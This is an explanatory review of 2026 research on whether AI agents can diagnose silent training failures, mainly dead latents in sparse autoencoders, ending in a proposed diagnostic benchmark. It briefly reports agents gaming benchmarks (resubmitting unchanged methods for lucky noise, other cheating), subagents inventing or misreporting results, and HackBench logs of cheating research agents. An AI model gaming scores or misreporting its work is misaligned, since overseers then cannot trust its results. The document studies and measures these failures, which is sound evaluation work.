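A commenter on the post objected that agents often optimize for noise, because they can try far more ideas than a person can and some will score well by luck. The commenter had seen this when automating research on probes. The last "improvement" in a well-known automated search by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was a change of random seed. Chanin agreed that his own study probably had a lot of this too, but he thought the method was still worthwhile if 90% of the output was noise and the rest contained a real insight.

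Variation between random seeds can't explain the whole gain, because F1 rose by 0.09 in Claude's search, while the spread over five seeds in the benchmark's original runs was too small to see on a plot for most SAEs. Luck could more easily explain a small effect such as TERM's. A bigger worry is that Claude tuned the SAE to one artificial model, which Chanin suspects partly explains its success. Another commenter's agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task by switching off latents whose removal would not hurt the reconstruction. That is higher than the supervised classifiers' 0.97, so their score is not an upper limit.

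The changes have not clearly transferred to SAEs trained on language models. There, LISTA with $\eta = 0.3$ seemed to break, and with a smaller $\eta$ Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. SAEBench, the usual set of tests for these SAEs, gives results that vary between runs and often conflict. Chanin estimates that testing one change properly can easily cost over $1,000 in compute. He still thinks the frequency sorting is almost certainly an improvement, but has not shown this on language models.

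His reply about noise is reasonable for a search that a person will check later, but less reassuring for diagnosis, where an agent usually has to act on its conclusion. If nine out of ten proposed causes are wrong, the researcher wastes nine runs on them.

### Open-ended research

Chanin's task had a clear score and a short training time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with neither advantage. They took the main research questions of two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use, plus GPU time. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

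The agents did all the engineering, though most of the surveyed collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. In one run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause. Nobody had planted such faults, but a crash is easy to notice, whereas a training run with dead latents finishes normally.

The agents' scientific reasoning was much weaker. They proposed hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, then rejected them after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. One agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. AI reviewers repeatedly found serious problems in the drafts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

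Tests with few runs make this sort of mistake likely. Suppose a change truly improves a score by one point, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent compares one run with the change to one without it, the change will look useless or harmful about 24% of the time. With five runs of each, this happens about 6% of the time. An agent that rejects hypotheses after one comparison will therefore discard many good ones, even if its code has no bugs.

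The agents caught some of their own errors. When a follow-up experiment appeared to reverse one agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. In five other cases, the main agent had been told to double-check and caught a result that a subagent had invented or misreported. Claude had no such instruction in its failed SAE experiment. This suggests that telling an agent when to be suspicious may matter a lot, but the models and tasks were different.

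A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although that agent found more realistic data. The evidence is limited to five runs on two questions, including two pilots, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were publicly sceptical of runaway AI self-improvement, and they publish much of the underlying material so others can check their judgment.

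### Training away documented failures

Agents do much better when the failure is already documented and there is a test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy. Researchers had already documented all ten and built public benchmarks for them. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, and each method was limited to about 30 minutes of model training.

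For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on larger models. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results.

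They also point out that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best would be expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The unseen benchmark guards against this, because luck on one test does not carry over to another. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score. Chen and colleagues found this and other forms of cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, and excluded those runs.

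Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce methods that generalised, which supports Chanin's plan to test on several artificial models. Each agent had to describe its method before training, and a separate model rejected the method if the code did something materially different. A similar check might have caught Claude's empty SAE experiment.

The study shows that agents can find remedies for a known problem by trying many of them, but not that they can find the cause, since an agent can reduce sycophancy without knowing why the model was sycophantic. Similarly, an agent could lower the number of dead latents by raising $k$ and leave a broken AuxK counter in place.

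In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurement, it had an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. These were general research tasks and did not test whether agents could diagnose documented or planted failures. Chanin's one remark about checking the code would also count as an intervention, and without it Claude's conclusion would have been wrong. A success rate that includes such cases is therefore weak evidence of what an agent would find alone.

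### Finding silent faults

SilentTrain Bench comes closest to testing the skill that SAE diagnosis requires. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build the benchmark from bugs that worsen a training run's results without stopping it or producing an error message. The tested agent gets the buggy code and must write a patch that restores performance. The bugs come from an existing collection of silent errors and the public histories of projects such as PyTorch and nanoGPT, so people had already found and documented them.

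The early versions were too easy. An AI judge objected that two tasks were textbook bugs which the models had probably memorised. One was a missing instruction to clear old gradients before computing new ones. Li and colleagues then split the process into two branches. In one, the agent continued alone. In the other, a person told it to use training jobs lasting several hours, supply complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade each patch by how the repaired code behaves. The final versions gave these average scores out of 100 over ten tasks:

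| Model under test | Built without further guidance | Built with human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 83.8 | 48.8 |

All three instructions changed together, so the scores don't show which one made the tasks harder. Excerpts would plausibly matter a lot, since they show the agent roughly where to look.

The agents in this benchmark also know that the code contains a bug, whereas someone with 40% dead latents doesn't know whether the problem is in the code, the settings or the activations.

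Li and colleagues also used HackBench to test whether models can find one bad step in a long record of work. It contains 169 logs of research agents that cheated on their task. The cheating was newly planted in 128 logs and occurred naturally in the other 41. The typical log has 264 commands, one of which is the cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored an average F1 of about 0.65 at identifying the exact commands. The models could only read the logs, whereas an agent diagnosing an SAE can also run tests.

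Two benchmarks of general software point to related weaknesses. *PROBE* (2026) contains 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 code repositories later fixed. Agents that searched the code for bugs tended to agree with each other but not with the maintainers. Some of the agents' other findings may be real bugs, because the benchmark leaves out those that nobody had fixed yet. Still, agreement between several agents is weak evidence that they have found the fault that matters.

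*WitnessGym* (2026) plants new bugs in programs and asks agents for a "witness", a test that exposes the faulty behaviour. Agents struggled more when they had to deal with more of the surrounding program. The gradient test in the invented SAE run is a witness in this sense, and it also depended on something outside the test, the saved counters.

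## Testing whether an agent can diagnose an unfamiliar failure

Most of these benchmarks use failures whose causes were already known. A researcher whose latents keep dying after every standard remedy may face a failure that nobody has explained, and an agent's score on known bugs is weak evidence of how well it would diagnose such a failure.

### Recalling, finding and explaining

An agent could respond to a run full of dead latents in three different ways. It could recall a remedy it has read about, find a bug by comparing what the code does with what it should do, or explain a failure that has no published explanation. In the third case, the code may be correct, and the agent has nothing to compare it with.

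An agent that answers "add AuxK" has shown only recall, because papers recommend AuxK for dead latents in general. It could give that answer without opening the logs, and would give it for a healthy run too. The answer can also seem right when AuxK leaves the cause in place. On the protein model ESM3, AuxK revived most of the dead latents but did not remove the mean offset that had caused them to die. On the worst models that Simon and colleagues tested, at least 75% of latents stayed dead even with AuxK.

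### A proposed test

The test described here is a proposal that nobody has run. Each agent gets a training script, a log, saved checkpoints, a sample of activations and a limited number of new training runs. The cases come from four groups:

| Group | Example | Effect of adding or keeping AuxK | What the agent has to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fault | TopK SAE on attention outputs, with no auxiliary loss | revives nearly all dead latents | the auxiliary loss is missing |
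| Planted bug | dead-latent counter adds steps instead of tokens | none, because AuxK never selects a latent | the counter is wrong |
| Planted bug | the optimiser never updates the input bias | little for always-negative latents | the bias never changes |
| Unfamiliar geometry | SAE on ESM3 or AlphaFold3 activations | partial or small | a constant offset silences latents before training |
| No fault | healthy run whose log uses a short window | unnecessary | the "dead" latents are only rare |

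To pass a faulty case, the agent must state the cause, log a prediction before the decisive experiment, and supply a repair that works when the scorer reruns it on new seeds. If the case is healthy, the agent must leave the run unchanged.

An agent can repair a failure without diagnosing it, and the untrained bias is an example. At an outlier severity $\gamma$ of 5, about 20% of latents start out negative on every input, and a frozen bias never revives them. Centring the activations out of habit would prevent these deaths but leave the bug in the code. If the agent has found the bug, it can predict that the bias will be identical in the first and last checkpoints.

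The same thing happened in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which planted faults in vision models, such as inverted colours or flipped convolution kernels, and asked agents running Claude Opus 5.5 to diagnose the faults and undo them by editing the weights. Some models had two faults, and undoing the inverted colours alone could recover 92–97% of the lost accuracy. This counted as a repair even though the second fault remained. Across all 162 runs on faulty models, agents repaired the model in 115 of 124 cases when their diagnosis was correct, 8 of 25 when it was partly correct and none of 13 when it was wrong.

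### The protein-model case

ESM3 and AlphaFold3 activations make the best main example because the usual remedy falls short on them and the explanation appeared only in May 2026. An agent without web access, whose model finished training before then, would have to work out the explanation itself.

Simon and colleagues' first diagnosis was also wrong, so the test should allow a wrong first hypothesis if the agent drops it when the evidence goes against it. The log must include every prediction, because otherwise an agent could make twenty and cite only the one that came true.

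A prediction is useful for diagnosis when it differs between the competing explanations. For example, few latents should be dead in the untrained SAE if outliers slowly break training, but most should already be dead if a constant offset keeps them from activating.

The agent could also make a harder prediction, that the same cause will produce the failure somewhere else. For example, it could add a constant vector to GPT-2 activations, on which almost no latents die, with the added vector eight times as long as the vector of standard deviations. It wouldn't need the formulas for the death rate, but it should expect an otherwise healthy SAE to lose most of its latents at step zero.

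The scorer could also ask the agent to predict how five other ESM3 layers will rank by share of dead latents, before training an SAE on any of them. There are 120 possible orders, so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time.

### Planting faults that have an effect

*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) planted faults in 59 small training programs from Stack Overflow by applying 27 kinds of source-code change. This produced 9,845 faulty training runs to compare with 4,382 correct ones.

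A planted fault may have no effect, however. Jahan's *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) counted a fault only if it changed training by a statistical criterion, and none of the weight-initialisation faults did. Li, Cai and colleagues applied a similar criterion in their main comparisons and also checked that an edit built from the answer key restored each model. The frozen SAE bias would fail such a check on GPT-2, where the mean activation is small, so the scorer has to plant this fault on activations with a larger mean.

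The test needs healthy runs as much as faulty ones. The vision agents edited none of the 21 fault-free models they received, but this result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 13%.

A scorer can also plant a false result instead of a fault. *InquiTree* (2026) occasionally gives agents a plausible but wrong experimental result and counts the error as spotted if the agent immediately repeats the experiment. An agent that repeated every experiment would score perfectly, so an SAE version should also count needless repeats. *InquiTree* suggests that giving agents more context may worsen their tunnel vision, because they try to keep the story coherent.

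### Contamination and hints

Given the May 2026 date, a model is less likely to have read the explanation than the cure. Recipes that centre the activations date back to 2023, so a model could have read one and recommend centring on ESM3 without knowing why it works. Its prediction about GPT-2 would reveal that gap in its understanding.

The DNA model Evo1 is a useful second case because centring alone is not enough there, but researchers had already connected low rank with dead latents by 2025. The training data of any model trained after May 2026 may also include the full explanation of both cases, so the scorer will need new failures.

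One could construct such a case from artificial 384-dimensional activations that form 50 tight clusters of equal size, with centres far apart in random directions. The overall mean would be small, with $\gamma$ around 0.14, and the effective rank would be about 46, or 12% of the dimensions, so neither published warning sign would indicate a problem. But within a cluster, nearly the same 64 latents would be selected on every token, and about two thirds of 8,192 latents would never fire. Whitening would probably help, so an agent could again find a cure by chance. It should get credit only if it identifies the clusters as the cause.

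Li, Cai and colleagues controlled for contamination by privately fine-tuning a public model and shuffling its internal channels. The shuffling leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes remembered weights useless. Agents repaired 8 of 9 faults in this version and 9 of 9 in the public one. This rules out memorised weights as the explanation for their success, but general knowledge of what such networks look like may still have helped.

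In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rediscover published findings about language models. They compared performance on papers from before and after each agent's knowledge cutoff, matched for difficulty. Agents did not do consistently better on the older papers, but some groups contained only one or two papers, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

An evaluator can control how much agents are told about a fault. In their first round, Li, Cai and colleagues told the agents that a fault existed, and the agents repaired 41 of 42 models. In the next round, the agents did not know there was a fault, and they repaired 14 of 24. The later faults were also harder, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the wording. Even the later instructions listed the places where a fault might be. For SAEs, a prompt that mentions dead latents, or a log with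 a separate column for always-negative ones, gives away part of the diagnosis. To measure the effect of the wording, an evaluator could use identical cases and tell half the agents "check this run" and the other half "this run has a bug".

### Budgets, baselines and scores

With enough compute, an agent can try every known remedy and keep whatever works without diagnosing the failure. A limit of four full-length training runs would prevent that and still leave room for a real experiment. Passes through an existing SAE can be unlimited, because the most informative checks need no training. A higher limit on training runs would not necessarily help. Two of the vision agents declared a faulty model healthy after using only three and five of their 50 permitted calls.

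The test also needs to compare the agent with a script. Li, Cai and colleagues wrote one after their main rounds, using what they had learned from the agents' solutions. It repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, compared with 33 for the agents. For SAEs, the equivalent is a program that runs the standard checks on the activations and the training run, then applies the matching remedy. An agent that does no better than this program only saves the work of writing it.

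The number of dead latents is a bad score on its own. LayerNorm lowered it on ESM3 but left the SAE with fewer biological concepts, and raising $k$ or weakening the sparsity penalty can lower it too. The scorer should hold L0 fixed and measure the dictionary's quality separately. It can compare latents with the true directions on artificial data, and count known concepts or use the monosemanticity score on ESM3. The monosemanticity score measures how similar the inputs that most strongly activate a latent are, according to a different model. Centring doubled the number of ESM3 latents scoring above 0.5.

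Results for the four groups should stay separate. If each group had 25 cases, an agent could pass every familiar, planted and healthy case, fail all the unfamiliar ones and still score 75% overall.

### How many failures the test needs

Suppose an agent explains 7 of 10 unfamiliar failures. With $\hat p$ the observed share, $n$ the number of cases and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

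If an agent correctly diagnoses the failure in 7 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 40% to 89%, so it might fail more often than it succeeds or might be very reliable. With 70 correct diagnoses in 100 trials, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%.

The second interval assumes 100 independent failures. Ten failures with ten seeds each are worth much less, because an agent that understands a failure once will tend to understand it again. If $m$ is the number of runs per failure and $\rho$ the correlation between their outcomes, the effective number of cases is

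$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 100 runs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to 47–86%. Jahan's study of evaluation strategies deals with this by resampling whole programs instead of single runs. In the same study, classifiers trained to name one of four fault types from training curves reached 47% accuracy when the same programs appeared in training and testing. On unseen programs they reached only 28%, where guessing gives 25%, because they had largely learned to recognise the program. These were simple statistical classifiers, but tuning an agent on one protein model could inflate its scores in the same way.

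Repeated runs are still useful because they show how consistent an agent is. On one *FIRE-Bench* task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

A small test can more easily show which of two methods is better than how often either one succeeds. If the agent explains 7 of 10 failures and the script explains none, all seven disagreements favour the agent. If the two methods were equally good, seven disagreements would all favour the agent in only 1 of 128 tests on average.

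### Whether general reasoning is enough

The best evidence that an agent can diagnose an unfamiliar failure comes from the last round that Li, Cai and colleagues ran. They built five kinds of fault that no script in their study covered, such as a layer with its sign inverted or kernels shifted by one position. The agents diagnosed and repaired all 15 models, typically with four calls. The script repaired 4 of them. The researchers had predicted 9 to 12 repairs.

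In an earlier case, two of three agents derived the fix for an object detector that had an extra 6 on one class bias. They reasoned that the class biases should sum to roughly zero, because the gradients on them cancel on every training example and the layer started near zero. They found that the sum was 6.03, all of it from one entry, and subtracted it without using labels or a clean copy of the model. Deriving the mean-offset explanation takes a similar amount of algebra, since it only requires splitting a pre-activation into a constant part and a varying part.

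Agents have also explained a result that could not have been in their models' training data. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran six agents without web access in a shared environment called Station. One task concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait, such as liking cats, from another model's apparently unrelated output. The agents found that the transfer failed when the trained add-on matrices had too high a rank, and that training them only in the early layers restored it. A paper released after the models' knowledge cutoffs reports the same dependence on rank. This is close to diagnosing an unfamiliar training failure, but it was a single run, and people picked out the promising findings afterwards. Du and Chung also cite a July 2026 post by Lawrence Feng whose title attributes success at every rank to the right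 learning rate and enough data. If Feng is right, the agents misidentified the cause even though their fix worked.

The planted vision faults, however, really did break something, and all of them are neat transformations, most with an exact inverse. In the ESM3 run, the code is correct and the activations are what the model produces. An agent has to notice that a sensible default doesn't suit the data, and it has no normal run to compare against unless it trains an SAE on another model.

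Agents did poorly when that record was missing or misleading. The object detector's stored activation statistics don't match its actual activations, and agents repaired only 7 of its 15 faulty models. All 12 faults that agents missed in the study were in models without a trustworthy reference. When Li, Cai and colleagues gave agents such a reference for a vision transformer, repairs rose from 4 of 12 to 8 of 12.

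The agents also tended to stop at the first fault they found. When a shuffled layer hid a flipped kernel, none of 12 runs on two of the models found the kernel. In Evo1, the offset similarly hides the low rank, so an agent that stopped after centring would miss the larger cause.

Research on other tasks supports this. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyses 1,794 records of coding agents and finds that failures mostly come from mistaken beliefs, start early and often stay hidden until it is too late to recover. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), agents had to make software systems faster. Of 982 attempts that scored zero, 48.7% contained correct code that did not speed up the system, often because the agent had worked on the wrong component. In *FIRE-Bench*, agents studying racial bias in medical predictions added race labels to patient notes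 without first removing existing clues to race, so they had no clean baseline. Those agents date from August 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Station gives the most direct measure of the gap between noticing and explaining. Its agents recovered 62.7% of the findings of three published papers, compared with 15.4% for a simpler system built on OpenAI's Codex. Memory of the papers can't explain the difference, since the Codex system used GPT-5.5, which was also one of Station's models. Station's agents did best at detecting patterns and much worse at causal experiments and mechanisms. They recovered only 41.9% of the findings on how small recurrent networks store and forget information. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 of the agents' other research proposals and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for dwelling on minor details.

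A current agent would probably solve the ESM3 case if it thought to count dead latents before training, because that count nearly identifies the activations as the source of the problem. The Evo1 case is harder and more informative because the agent would have to keep investigating after its first repair partly worked.
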